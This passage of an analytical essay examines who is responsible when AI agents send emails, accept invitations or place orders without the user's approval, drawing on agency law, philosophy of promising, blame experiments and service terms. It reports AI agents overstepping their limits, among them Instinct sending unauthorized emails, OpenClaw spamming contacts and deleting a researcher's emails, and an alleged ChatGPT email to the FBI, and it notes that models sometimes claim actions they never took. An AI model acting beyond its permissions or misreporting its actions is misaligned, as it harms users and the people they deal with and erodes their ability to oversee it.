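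Yeh could also challenge the fee on grounds unrelated to AI. US courts can refuse to enforce a fee for breaking a contract if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A $200 fee may be modest for a party of eight at an expensive restaurant, but it looks more like a penalty for a party of two if the restaurant filled the table ten minutes later. The restaurant might answer that the fee is the agreed price of cancelling, which courts examine less strictly.

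He has no general right to withdraw in the United States. He couldn't withdraw from a dinner reservation in Paris or Berlin either, because the EU's right of withdrawal doesn't cover restaurant bookings for a specific date, and the restaurant doesn't have to offer a withdrawal button for them. He can cancel free of charge only if the restaurant's terms allow it and he discovers the booking in time.

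If the restaurant charged a credit card, Yeh could dispute the payment. He shouldn't tell the card company that a stranger used his card, because he knows where the booking came from. He could say that he had asked only for a search, had never accepted the table and had not seen the fee. He could attach his instruction and Instinct's log. The restaurant would send its cancellation terms and the booking record. If he had given Instinct the card to make purchases, the decisions about borrowed cards would count against him. With a debit card, he would also face Regulation E's exclusion for people the consumer has given access to.

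Card companies sometimes side with the diner even when the booking is clearly valid and a strict reading of the restaurant's terms might support the charge. In the case that prompted WBUR's programme, a small Boston restaurant charged a New York man $250 for cancelling after he fell ill and went into hospital. Entrepreneur reported that he won his card dispute by providing documents about his stay. His case didn't involve an AI agent, and hospital records are more persuasive than a log from the software that made the booking.

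If Yeh had discovered the booking before dinner and decided to go, he would have ratified it. He would then have owed the restaurant for his meal, but not the $200.

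## Disowning a message or promise that no court would enforce

Most messages an AI agent sends in a user's name will never lead to a lawsuit. The agent might tell a friend that the user is coming to dinner, apologise to a neighbour, or complain to a colleague about a missed deadline. The recipient may still plan around the message, feel hurt by it or think worse of the user. A user who discovers such a message has to decide what she owes the person who believed it, and that person may doubt her when she says she didn't write it.

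### Whether an unaware user has promised anything

Philosophers disagree about why people must keep their promises. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) contrasts two answers. Many philosophers treat promising as a social practice whose rules people have a duty to follow. Others think breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints, and Scanlon developed the best-known version of this view. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a third answer, that promising is a power to take on a duty by choosing to.

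In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Raz defines normative powers as abilities to change people's duties and rights "by acts intended to achieve these changes". Someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport, for example, intentionally creates a duty to provide it. Raz thinks people have this power because it is valuable to them, since committing themselves to others lets them cooperate, form relationships and shape their own lives.

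Suppose Maria's AI agent accepts a dinner invitation she has never seen. On Raz's account, she has promised nothing, because she did nothing intending to take on a duty to go. Treating the acceptance as her promise would also defeat the purpose of the power to promise, since her software could then commit her time without her involvement.

Scanlon starts from what the recipient expects. Under his Principle F (for fidelity), a person A must do something for another person B, unless B agrees otherwise or A has a special justification, if six conditions hold:

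1. A deliberately gets B to expect that A will do it.
2. A knows that B wants to be sure of this.
3. A is trying to make B sure, and has good reason to think it has worked.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A wants B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this further knowledge and intention.

The first condition fails if Maria doesn't know about the email. Her friend mistakenly thinks she meant to reassure him. John Rawls's version of the practice view gives the same result, because it requires a promise to be voluntary and deliberate.

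Contract law might have held Maria to her builder's price because a contract depends on how the words look to the reader. But under all three of these accounts of promising, a promise depends on what the speaker was doing, so a friend who received an equally convincing email has no promise from her, though he may still have other complaints.

The difference affects what Maria should say to the host. Someone who has promised to come has to ask the host to release her. Maria doesn't need his permission to stay home, but he is waiting for her because of an email from her account, and she is best placed to tell him the truth.

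### What a user takes on by setting up an AI agent

Maria chose to connect her mailbox to software that can answer invitations, though she didn't choose the dinner. How far connecting the mailbox commits her depends partly on what she wanted the software to do.

The consultant who told her AI agent in March to accept a client's meeting requests wanted those acceptances to count as hers. Raz's account seems to allow promises made in advance and in general terms, as when someone tells a brother to agree to whatever date suits the family. On that reading, she has promised to attend the September meeting even though she has forgotten the rule. But her intention also limits the promise, so if she had only the spring project in mind, she never took on a duty to attend meetings after it ended, however she worded the rule. She would probably find it harder to disown the acceptance under agency law.

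Scanlon's account covers users who intended nothing of the kind more fully than Raz's does. Besides Principle F, his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) includes a principle of due care, which requires people to avoid carelessly leading others into reasonable but false expectations if they have good reason to believe that those others would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. Under a further principle, someone who has led another person to expect something, intentionally or through negligence, must take reasonable steps to keep that person from suffering a significant loss as a result. A timely warning or compensation can be enough. Only Principle F requires the person to do what they led the other to expect.

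Whether a user has been negligent depends on what she had reason to expect. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes an "autonomous personal assistant" that may engage third parties on the user's behalf. According to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*, the terms of service let the assistant enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user. Someone who connects her main mailbox on those terms has had fair warning, although few people read them. She has a better excuse if her agent normally asks before each email and once fails to, because she has taken more care.

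Even a careful user owes the recipient a correction, because she can now end a false belief about herself with a single message. She would have the same reason to write if a stranger had forged the email. The duty to correct therefore doesn't depend on fault, though the duty to compensate the recipient for losses mostly does.

### A dinner invitation and a job reference

Suppose the invitation came from Maria's friend Tom, who is cooking for six on Saturday. If she finds the acceptance her agent sent on Wednesday, she only has to tell him that she hadn't agreed to it and whether she can come. If she finds it at five o'clock on Saturday, Tom has already bought the food and may have turned away another guest. Telling him then can't prevent the loss, so if she is free, the obvious thing to do is go.

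Maria would be going to save Tom's evening, not to keep her word, and that matters if her sister needs her that night. On Scanlon's account, breaking a promise wrongs the recipient even if he loses nothing by it, so a real promise would count for something however little Tom had prepared. Without a promise, Maria has to weigh her sister's need only against a spoiled dinner and Tom's disappointment. If she discovers the acceptance on Sunday, she owes him an explanation and something to make up for the evening, such as a return invitation. He would probably find an offer to pay for the food odd.

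The promise of a job reference is more serious. Priya, a former colleague, asks Maria for a reference by Friday, and Maria's AI agent replies that Maria will gladly write one. Priya lists Maria on her application and asks nobody else. A court would rarely enforce this promise because Priya gave nothing in return, although US courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on a promise. If no reference arrives, Priya may lose the job without learning why, and Maria can't replace it.

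A quick correction is much more useful to Priya than a later apology, because on Monday she can still ask someone else. By Thursday night she probably can't, and the only way to prevent her loss is for Maria to write the reference. An hour's work seems reasonable to expect of Maria, since she chose to use the software that made the mistake. She may therefore have to do exactly what the agent promised.

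But Maria can't owe Priya more than an honest reference. If she thought Priya's work was poor, she could offer to confirm Priya's dates and duties, and warn her that the letter would contain nothing else. The mistake would be harder to fix if the agent had already sent the employer a glowing letter. The employer would be relying on an opinion Maria doesn't hold, and if she corrected it, Priya could lose the job through no fault of her own. Maria should still tell the employer that she didn't write the letter, and could offer an accurate one.

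She may not always have to explain the AI agent's part. She could tell Tom that she can't make it after all, which corrects his expectation but implies that she had accepted and changed her mind. If she explains, he can ask which of her other messages she wrote herself. He has a strong claim to know if the agent has been answering him for months. If it sent him only one line about dinner, the explanation may hurt him more than it helps, because he would learn that she lets software answer her friends.

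Apologies and accusations can be harder to correct than promises. If an agent apologises to Maria's brother after a quarrel and she disowns the apology, he will conclude that she isn't sorry, and he may be more hurt than if he had never received one. She could instead adopt the apology as her own if she means it. If the agent accuses someone, she has to say whether she believes the accusation, because "My AI sent it" denies only that she meant to send it.

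### One email, 500 texts and an alleged report to the FBI

Katie Jacobs Stanton had almost nothing to correct after Instinct sent an email for her. In a post online, she called the software "a little naughty" for sending it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) dates the incident to 21 August 2026. The recipient apparently had no reason to expect anything of her because of the email, so she had no loss to prevent. Writing again to disown a harmless message could have caused more confusion than the message itself.

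Stanton nevertheless told the software that it had broken her trust, and disconnected her email. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero", she wrote in the post that Captain Compliance reproduces. The email was harmless, but it showed her that Instinct could send something she hadn't seen, and the next message might not be harmless. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an automatically generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classifies the reports about Instinct as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had documented actual harm. That makes sense if harm means a loss to someone, but it leaves out why Stanton stopped letting the product use her email.

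Disconnecting the mailbox couldn't take back the email already sent. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, has since said it changed the product to block certain actions, according to the AI Incident Database.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had much more to clear up. He started using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 and had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage. According to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star, OpenClaw sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

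Apple lets people withdraw an iMessage for two minutes after sending it, but the recipient can still see that they did. Nobody could withdraw hundreds of messages that way. Boyd's best course was to cut off the agent's access and then send each contact one short apology. His wife could ask him what was going on, but an acquaintance who seldom heard from him might have suspected a scam or a stolen phone. Such people mainly needed to know that they could ignore the messages. Spam leads few people to expect anything, so Boyd owed them much less than Maria would owe Priya.

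Boyd blamed the software, which he called dangerous and "released way too early". Its creator, Peter Steinberger, said that OpenClaw wasn't finished and was meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He also said that the main security breaches come from users who don't read the guidelines. If he is right, Boyd shares responsibility for giving an unfinished tool access to his messages. Either way, Boyd owed his contacts an apology, because they had never agreed to any risk.

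The most alarming of the three cases may not have happened. On 20 September 2026, Katie Miller posted screenshots on X of a Reddit discussion in which a user said ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without being told to. Her post drew more than 8.2 million views, and Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covered the claim the same day. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that no independent evidence confirmed the email was sent.

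The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT saying that it searched the mailbox and sent the email, then promising no more unauthorised actions. Even if the screenshots are genuine, they are weak evidence that it did these things, because AI models sometimes report actions they haven't taken. A copy of the email in the Gmail sent folder would be much better evidence, and an acknowledgement from the FBI would be better still.

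The claim isn't absurd, though. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a Reddit user said that ChatGPT had started a conversation by asking about the user's first week at high school. OpenAI attributed this to a glitch. That event was far less serious than an email to the police, but it is a reason not to dismiss a report merely because it sounds strange.

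If the FBI did receive such an email, its sender can't recall it. A second message would add a correction to whatever record the FBI keeps, but wouldn't remove the first. The correction should say who sent the email and also which of its claims the user disputes, particularly if the email accused somebody. The user should also send it quickly, before an investigator visits the person accused.

### Whether people believe "my AI sent it"

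People most readily believe a user's denial when the message looks like something no person would send. Boyd's contacts could see that he was unlikely to have typed hundreds of texts himself. Jack Luo's complaint that his dating profile didn't show who he was is also easier to believe because the profile was so unlike him. The better an AI agent imitates its user, the less convincing the user's denial will be. A polite acceptance of Tom's dinner invitation, in Maria's usual style, looks exactly like one she wrote herself and now regrets.

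An older excuse, "I was hacked", has the same weakness. In July 2026 the X account of Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, posted a thread praising the conversion of traditional assets into digital tokens. The thread later disappeared. Three days after the posts, Ventresca (2026) reported in *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky's X account was hijacked* that a source with knowledge of the matter attributed them to a cyberattack. Chesky regularly posts on X about business, so readers could easily have taken the thread for his own opinion.

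Unlike a hacking victim, who can blame an intruder, the user of an AI agent has to admit that she gave the software access to her account, so even people who believe her may hold her responsible. Some users accept this openly. Summer Yue, the safety researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, called it a "rookie mistake", as Fortune (2026) reported. She had tested the agent on a small practice inbox before using it on her real one, which was so large that the agent lost her instruction to check with her first. Her explanation is easy to believe because it doesn't clear her of blame. A user who tells the recipient of a message "I let an assistant answer my mail and should have checked it" makes the same kind of admission, which gives the recipient less reason to suspect a convenient lie.

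### Experiments on blame and apologies

Several experiments suggest that people blame a human less when a machine is involved. Hohenstein and Jung found this with AI-suggested replies in text conversations. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022), decision-makers could delegate a decision affecting other people to a machine or to another person. Those who delegated to the machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated to a person.

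Companies seem to benefit similarly. Across eight experiments in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when a harmful error was made by an algorithm rather than a person. Consumers saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and so as less responsible. The advantage shrank when the algorithm seemed human, or when its task was subjective or interactive. A personal AI agent that chats with a user's friends has all these features, so blaming the agent may help its user less than blaming an algorithm would help a bank after a faulty calculation.

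People care who wrote a personal message, so a user who disowns one may be blamed less but still not forgiven. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) had 208 adults write to an imaginary friend about a personal situation, such as burnout or a conflict with a colleague. Everyone received a reply, and the researchers told some participants that the friend had used AI to write it. These participants were less satisfied with the friendship than those who thought the friend had written the reply alone. Help from another person had a similar effect, which suggests that participants minded the friend's lack of effort more than the use of AI.

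Using AI can also weaken an apology. In experiments on colleagues who speak different languages, *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) found that people judged an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, if they knew the sender had used AI tools to communicate it. A user who wants to apologise for her agent's message should therefore write the apology herself. If the agent sends it, the recipient has good reason to doubt that she even knows about the problem.

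None of these studies tested a user who said that an AI agent had written to someone without her knowledge. Her excuse depends on the recipient believing her, but the researchers told participants how the AI was involved, so participants didn't have to judge whether a sender was telling the truth.

### Telling a false excuse from a true one

A user can falsely blame an AI agent for a message and be believed, because agents do sometimes send messages their users didn't intend. A man who insults his landlord by email late at night can say the next morning that his agent misread an instruction, even if he typed the email himself or told the agent to send it. He may also have given the agent a hint and hoped it would go further than he was willing to go himself.

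Experiments on cheating suggest that many people would take the opportunity to hint. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In their main task, people earned more money by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set a machine's general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them seek profit without telling it to lie.

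These participants wanted money and didn't have to make excuses to a victim. But an instruction such as "sort things out with my landlord, and be firm" gives a user a similar way to get a harsh message sent and then deny having wanted it. The user may not know exactly what he wanted. In that case there is no clear line between a false excuse and a true one, and even a complete log may not settle whether he wanted the message sent.

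Most recipients will have much less than a complete log. The table shows what various kinds of evidence could add.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What a dishonest user could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The account's record of connected software | A story about an AI agent that had no access at the time | Blame an agent that did have access |
| A technical sign that a program submitted the email | An email typed in the ordinary mail app | Deny having asked the agent to send it |
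| The AI company's log of instructions and actions | Denial of a clear instruction | Give vague instructions, or claim to have meant something else |
| A correction sent before anyone complains | An excuse invented in response to a complaint | Regret a message quickly and disown it just as quickly |
| A screenshot of the AI's apology | Very little | Forge it, or accuse the AI until it apologises |

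People do forge such screenshots. OpenAI examined a viral post on X that seemed to expose an account as an AI-run Russian troll because it contained code with an instruction to argue for the Trump administration. OpenAI concluded that someone had written the post by hand. The code wasn't valid, and it got the name of OpenAI's model wrong. A screenshot without such mistakes could still be fake, since a more careful forger would look up the right name.

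The log is the strongest evidence, but usually only the user and the AI company can see it. Tom can hardly demand to see Maria's log over a dinner invitation, and it may contain private messages from other people. She could show him only the lines about his invitation, but he would have to trust that she hadn't left out an earlier instruction to accept.

Between friends, what the user does next is often more informative. Stanton disconnected her email even though it inconvenienced her. Someone who had wanted the message sent would have less reason to do that, or to pay for the recipient's losses. Timing is less reliable, because a user who disowns a message only after it has caused trouble may be lying, or may have learned of it only from the complaint. The recipient can also ask whether the user gained something from the message and is trying to keep it. If a man says his AI agent accidentally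 bullied a neighbour into moving a fence, but he leaves the fence where it now stands, the neighbour has good reason not to believe him.

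## Who bears the cost when the user disowns the act

When a user disowns an AI agent's act, someone still bears the loss. Suppose Maria asks her AI agent what made-to-measure blinds would cost, and the agent orders them from a small workshop for $600. By the time she finds the confirmation, the workshop has spent $350 on fabric and labour, and she has bought curtains. The blinds fit nobody else's windows. The workshop doesn't refund custom orders, and even the EU's right to withdraw from online purchases excludes goods made to the customer's measurements.

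If the law releases Maria from the order, the workshop loses the $350. If not, she pays $600 for blinds she has no use for. The company that makes the AI agent pays nothing either way, unless a law or its own promise requires it to.

### The user, the maker or the recipient

Maria chose to use an AI agent and decided which accounts to connect, and it saves her time whenever it works. The workshop had no say in those choices, so it seems fair that she should pay when the agent gets something wrong. Making her pay also removes the temptation to blame the software for an order she merely regrets, a claim the workshop could rarely disprove.

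But she has little control over how the software she chose behaves. Two people can give the same agent the same instruction under the same settings, and only one may end up with blinds. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, some agents overstepped more than twice as often as others. A buyer who knew these figures could choose a safer product, but few buyers see them. Checking every message herself would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

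The maker can do more than the user because it can study failures across all its users and change a default setting for everyone at once. After the complaints about Instinct, its maker changed the product to block certain actions, which no user could have done. A maker can also spread a $600 loss over many subscriptions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place accident costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and for many unnoticed commitments that is probably the maker.

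However, the maker doesn't know what Maria wanted. If it had to refund every purchase a user later called unrequested, Maria would have less reason to write clear instructions, and some users would claim refunds for things they had stopped wanting. Careful users would pay for careless ones through higher subscription fees. It is also unclear which company should pay when one trains the model and another builds the product. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told California legislators that liability requires balancing the roles of the underlying model, the application and the end user.

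Unlike Maria and the maker, the workshop knows when it will cut the fabric and make the order impossible to undo. It could phone her first. But nothing about this order looks suspicious, so the workshop would have to phone every customer, and people who have never used an AI agent would share the cost of the calls. A confirmation email would be cheaper, but the agent that placed the order might answer it.

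### What a human assistant would owe the workshop

If a human assistant had ordered the blinds without permission, the law could protect both Maria and the workshop from the loss. A person who makes a contract in someone else's name implicitly promises the other side that they have the authority to do so, which lawyers call the warranty of authority. If the assistant had no power to bind Maria, that promise would be false, and the assistant would have to compensate the workshop.

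The classic case is *Collen v Wright*, which an English court decided in 1857. Wright, a land agent, agreed in the owner's name to let a farm to Collen for twelve and a half years. The owner had never authorised such a lease and refused to grant it. Wright had honestly believed he had the authority, but the court still made his estate pay for Collen's losses.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency contains the same rule for the United States. The compensation includes the profit the recipient expected, so the workshop could claim $600 from the assistant, not just the $350 it had spent. The assistant owes nothing if Maria ratifies the order, if the workshop knew he had no authority, or if he had told the workshop he was not vouching for his authority.

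When a user disowns an order that an AI agent placed with a workshop, the workshop can't recover its loss from the agent, which has no money. The agent's maker is the obvious candidate to pay instead, since it built and sold the software. The workshop could then claim from someone who can afford to pay, and it wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

Such a rule could also lead makers to disclose more. A human assistant can avoid the warranty by giving notice, and a maker could presumably do the same by noting in each message that an AI agent wrote it and the user hasn't confirmed it. This would protect the maker, and the workshop would know to check with Maria before cutting any fabric.

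The comparison is weaker when the agent writes from Maria's own mailbox. A human assistant is liable because he claimed to act for someone else, but the workshop thinks Maria wrote the email herself, and the agent's maker has told the workshop nothing. A US court would probably treat the software as Maria's instrument and hold her to the order. The workshop would then get its $600 from her, and she would need compensation.

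The warranty would therefore help recipients mainly when the contract doesn't bind the user, for example because the agent wrote from its own address to someone who had never dealt with the user. When the contract does bind Maria, the more relevant duty is the one in Riedl and Desai's courier example, where a human assistant who overspends may have to pay the difference. If the agent's maker took over that duty, it would reimburse Maria for the blinds.

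### Air Canada and its chatbot

Air Canada has already had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that stated the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets and applied within days, but Air Canada refused him a refund.

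In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

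Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, but it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Maria's liability is harder to establish than Air Canada's. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website for customers to rely on, and could check the answers against its own fares policy. Maria bought a general-purpose product that she can't inspect, and she never invited the workshop to deal with it. She is a private customer and the workshop is a business, so a court might hesitate to find that she owed it the same duty of care. If she did owe that duty, the result could depend on whether she had set her agent to ask before buying.

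The legal basis of a claim also affects how much can be recovered. Compensation for misrepresentation aims to put people in the position they would have been in without the false statement, so the workshop would recover its $350. It would get its expected profit only through a contract or a warranty of authority. In Moffatt's case the distinction made little difference, because the award roughly equaled the discount the chatbot had promised.

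The decision doesn't bind other courts. In a message to other academic lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial, though he expected many similar cases.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's legislators cited Air Canada's argument when they decided to prohibit it. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm a plaintiff alleges.

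Vogel describes the law as preventing companies from making this argument, but California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is not limited to companies. It covers Maria because she used AI, and it also covers the maker. If a misdirected email from her agent harmed someone and they sued her in California, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the software had acted on its own.

The law doesn't make her liable, though. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, feared it would create strict liability (liability without fault). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill leaves the basis for liability unchanged and only removes one theoretical defence. The plaintiff still has to prove a contract, negligence or another ground. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), there were no examples of a defendant using the defence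 successfully, so the law may change few results.

The statute also leaves open several questions about unnoticed commitments. A defendant may still offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Maria could therefore blame the maker's faulty software, and the maker could blame her vague instruction, but the statute doesn't specify how a court should divide the loss between them.

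The line between autonomy and foreseeability is also unclear. An earlier analysis, which the Assembly committee quoted in May 2025, described the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might exclude relevant evidence, and amendments in September clarified that defendants may present evidence about foreseeability. A lawyer who can't argue that the AI acted autonomously may now use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

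Maria's best argument against the workshop is that she asked only for a price, so the order was not her act. The committee wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would argue that the AI had acted outside its authority, as principals sometimes argue about human agents, but it didn't answer the question. Maria could say that her argument is a denial rather than a defence, because the workshop has to prove that she made a contract. It is also unclear whether an unpaid invoice counts as harm that the AI caused. The committee thought the bill applied to any civil action, but most of its examples were claims for injury, deception and discrimination.

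### What users agree to

If Maria pays the workshop and tries to recover the money from the agent's maker, she will first have to deal with the terms she accepted at sign-up. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), as updated on 13 November, make users of Dots "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also supervise the agent, including by reviewing its actions and communications. They must monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider. Reporting the payment may not help Maria, because payment law often treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave the software access.

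Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI provides the service "as is" and excludes indirect and consequential damages. It caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the cap is $240.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are stricter. Users are responsible for "all Actions" that Claude takes on their behalf, and they acknowledge that the Actions may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic excludes both direct and indirect damages and bases its liability cap on only six months of fees.

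OpenClaw's users have even less to claim. Claw Times, citing Business Insider, reports that the software's open-source licence offers no warranty and excludes the authors' liability. One user spent more than eight hours setting it up to work on confidential board documents, found invented data and wrong calculations in the results, and asked for a refund. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, offered a full refund, which came to zero because the user had paid nothing.

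| | ChatGPT and Dots | Claude | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the agent's actions | User | User | User, in practice |
| Losses the terms exclude | Indirect and consequential | All, including direct | All |
| Most that Maria could recover of her $600, at $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120, if the exclusion of all damages fails | $0 |
| Refund of the subscription | Only where the law requires it | Generally only where the law requires it | Nothing to refund |

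The amounts in the table are maximums. Maria would have to show that OpenAI broke its contract or the law to recover anything, and OpenAI could reply that the price of the blinds is a consequential loss. Its terms send most disputes to arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating the account, but they allow individual claims in small claims court, which would suit a $600 dispute. They also prohibit class actions, and few people would hire a lawyer over one set of blinds unless they could sue together with many other customers.

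Anthropic's terms could also defeat a rule requiring it to compensate recipients. Its users agree to cover its losses and legal fees from claims related to actions Claude takes for them. If the workshop won $600 from Anthropic, the company could try to collect the money from Maria. OpenAI asks this only of businesses and organisations. A law intended to leave the loss with makers would have to stop them from passing it back to users by contract.

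Loyal Agents surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products, including Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and classified all four as implicitly placing the risk on the user. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. After buying Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, Meta made users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do there, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*.

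These terms apply only as far as the law allows, and consumer law in many countries restricts them. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. An EU directive on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes software producers liable for injury, damaged property and lost data even if they were not at fault. It does not cover a purely financial loss, such as an unwanted order.

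The terms also bind only the user and the maker. The workshop never agreed to them, so it could still sue the maker if it had a legal ground. Such a suit would be difficult in the United States, where courts rarely let people recover a purely financial loss from a careless company they have had no dealings with.

### Why insurers struggle to price the risk

Insurance could let users, makers or recipients exchange an unpredictable loss for a regular premium. To set the premium, an insurer multiplies the expected frequency of losses by their average cost, then adds its expenses and a margin. If one customer in 100 had a $600 loss each year, the premium would be $6 a year before expenses and margin.

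Li thinks insurers don't yet know how to price the risk, for two reasons. Records of what an agent did are thin, so an insurer can't easily tell an agent's mistake from an instruction the customer regrets. And the same request can lead to different actions, which makes past claims a poor guide to future ones, especially when the maker replaces the model every few months. An update could also make thousands of agents commit the same error in the same week, and insurers prefer losses that are spread out over time.

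In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an AI agent that writes for an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant without anyone noticing. Li assigns the case to errors and omissions insurance, which covers professionals for mistakes in their work. A private user like Maria usually has no such policy. The liability part of a home insurance policy generally covers injuries and damage to other people's property, not the price of unwanted blinds.

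The Senate Appropriations Committee expected that public agencies using AI might pay more for liability insurance because California's law would expose them to more lawsuits, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

### Remedies that makers fix in advance

Makers could also promise compensation before anything goes wrong. Vogel proposes that, before releasing an assistant, companies decide who will investigate its unauthorised actions, who can stop them and how users will be "made whole" if, for example, it wrongly cancels a flight. The proposal draws on an exercise in which her organisation, EqualAI, took senior executives through a simulated crisis at an imaginary company. The company's contracts with its AI suppliers didn't specify who was responsible when an agent made a mistake, and its records weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done.

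Consumer terms already make the user responsible, so for private users the proposal would mean replacing that rule. Vogel doesn't set an amount or explain how to prove that an action was unauthorised. The maker usually holds the best records, so it would be judging a claim against itself unless someone independent could examine them. The proposal also mentions only users. A full refund to Maria would let her pay the workshop, but if she had already got out of the contract, the workshop would get nothing.

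Purchases through Meta's AI agent Muse come with some protections from the payment service Link, including free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*. A user who receives a lamp she didn't ask for may be able to send it back without proving what she told Muse. The protections also cover lost goods and price drops, and resemble those a shop or card company might offer. They don't help when an agent accepts an offer by email or makes a promise to a client, because there is nothing to return.

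A maker could go further and refund unrequested purchases, up to a fixed amount, whenever its own log shows no approval from the user. This would be quick to check and would cover the eggs bought without Geoffrey Fowler's approval. It would be harder to apply when the agent acts under a loose instruction, like Jack Luo's, or under a standing permission the user has forgotten. The maker would want to exclude purchases made under standing permissions, but users would then lose the refund by using the feature that saves them the most time.

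### One order under different rules

The table shows what each party gains or loses on Maria's blinds under different rules, leaving out legal costs. The workshop's $250 is the profit it expected from the sale.

| Rule | Maria | Workshop | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is free of the contract and nobody compensates the workshop | $0 | −$350 | $0 |
| Maria has to pay for the order | −$600 | +$250 | $0 |
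| Maria pays, and OpenAI's terms apply with the maximum payout of $240 | −$360 | +$250 | −$240 |
| Maria pays, and the maker refunds her in full | $0 | +$250 | −$600 |
| Maria is free of the contract, and the maker covers the workshop's costs | $0 | $0 | −$350 |

The losses in each row total $350, the value of the wasted fabric and labour. Once the workshop has cut the fabric, the rules can only determine who bears that loss. They can reduce future losses only by changing what people do before the next order.

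Suppose one in 200 orders that AI agents place with the workshop is unwanted, a figure made up for this example. If each unwanted order wastes $350, the expected waste per order is $1.75. Phoning the customer would cost the workshop $5 in staff time. Reading a clear question from the agent, such as "Order these blinds for $600, non-refundable?", would take Maria a minute, which she values at 50 cents. If both methods catch the mistake, only the question costs less than the expected waste.

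If the workshop bears the loss, it won't phone to confirm an order of this size, because adding $1.75 to its prices would be cheaper. Customers who order without an AI agent would pay the increase too. The workshop would phone only when a mistake would waste more than $1,000. It might also demand a deposit, but an agent with Maria's card could pay that without telling her.

If Maria bears the loss, each order costs her an expected $3, so she should want her agent to ask her first. But she has to know about the risk and find the right setting. If she believes that only one order in 5,000 goes wrong, she will estimate the expected cost at 12 cents and may turn the questions off.

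A maker that had to refund Maria in full would know the error rate better than she does, and it could make its agent ask her by default. At $3 per order, four such orders a month would cost the maker $12, more than half of a $20 subscription, so it would have good reason to make the agent ask before any non-refundable purchase or to stop it from making them. But a full refund would leave Maria no financial reason to read the question, and people in Yan's experiment approved many actions they hadn't requested. If the maker also refunded orders she had approved without reading, a minute's reading would be worth 50 cents to her only if she bore more than $100 of each loss.
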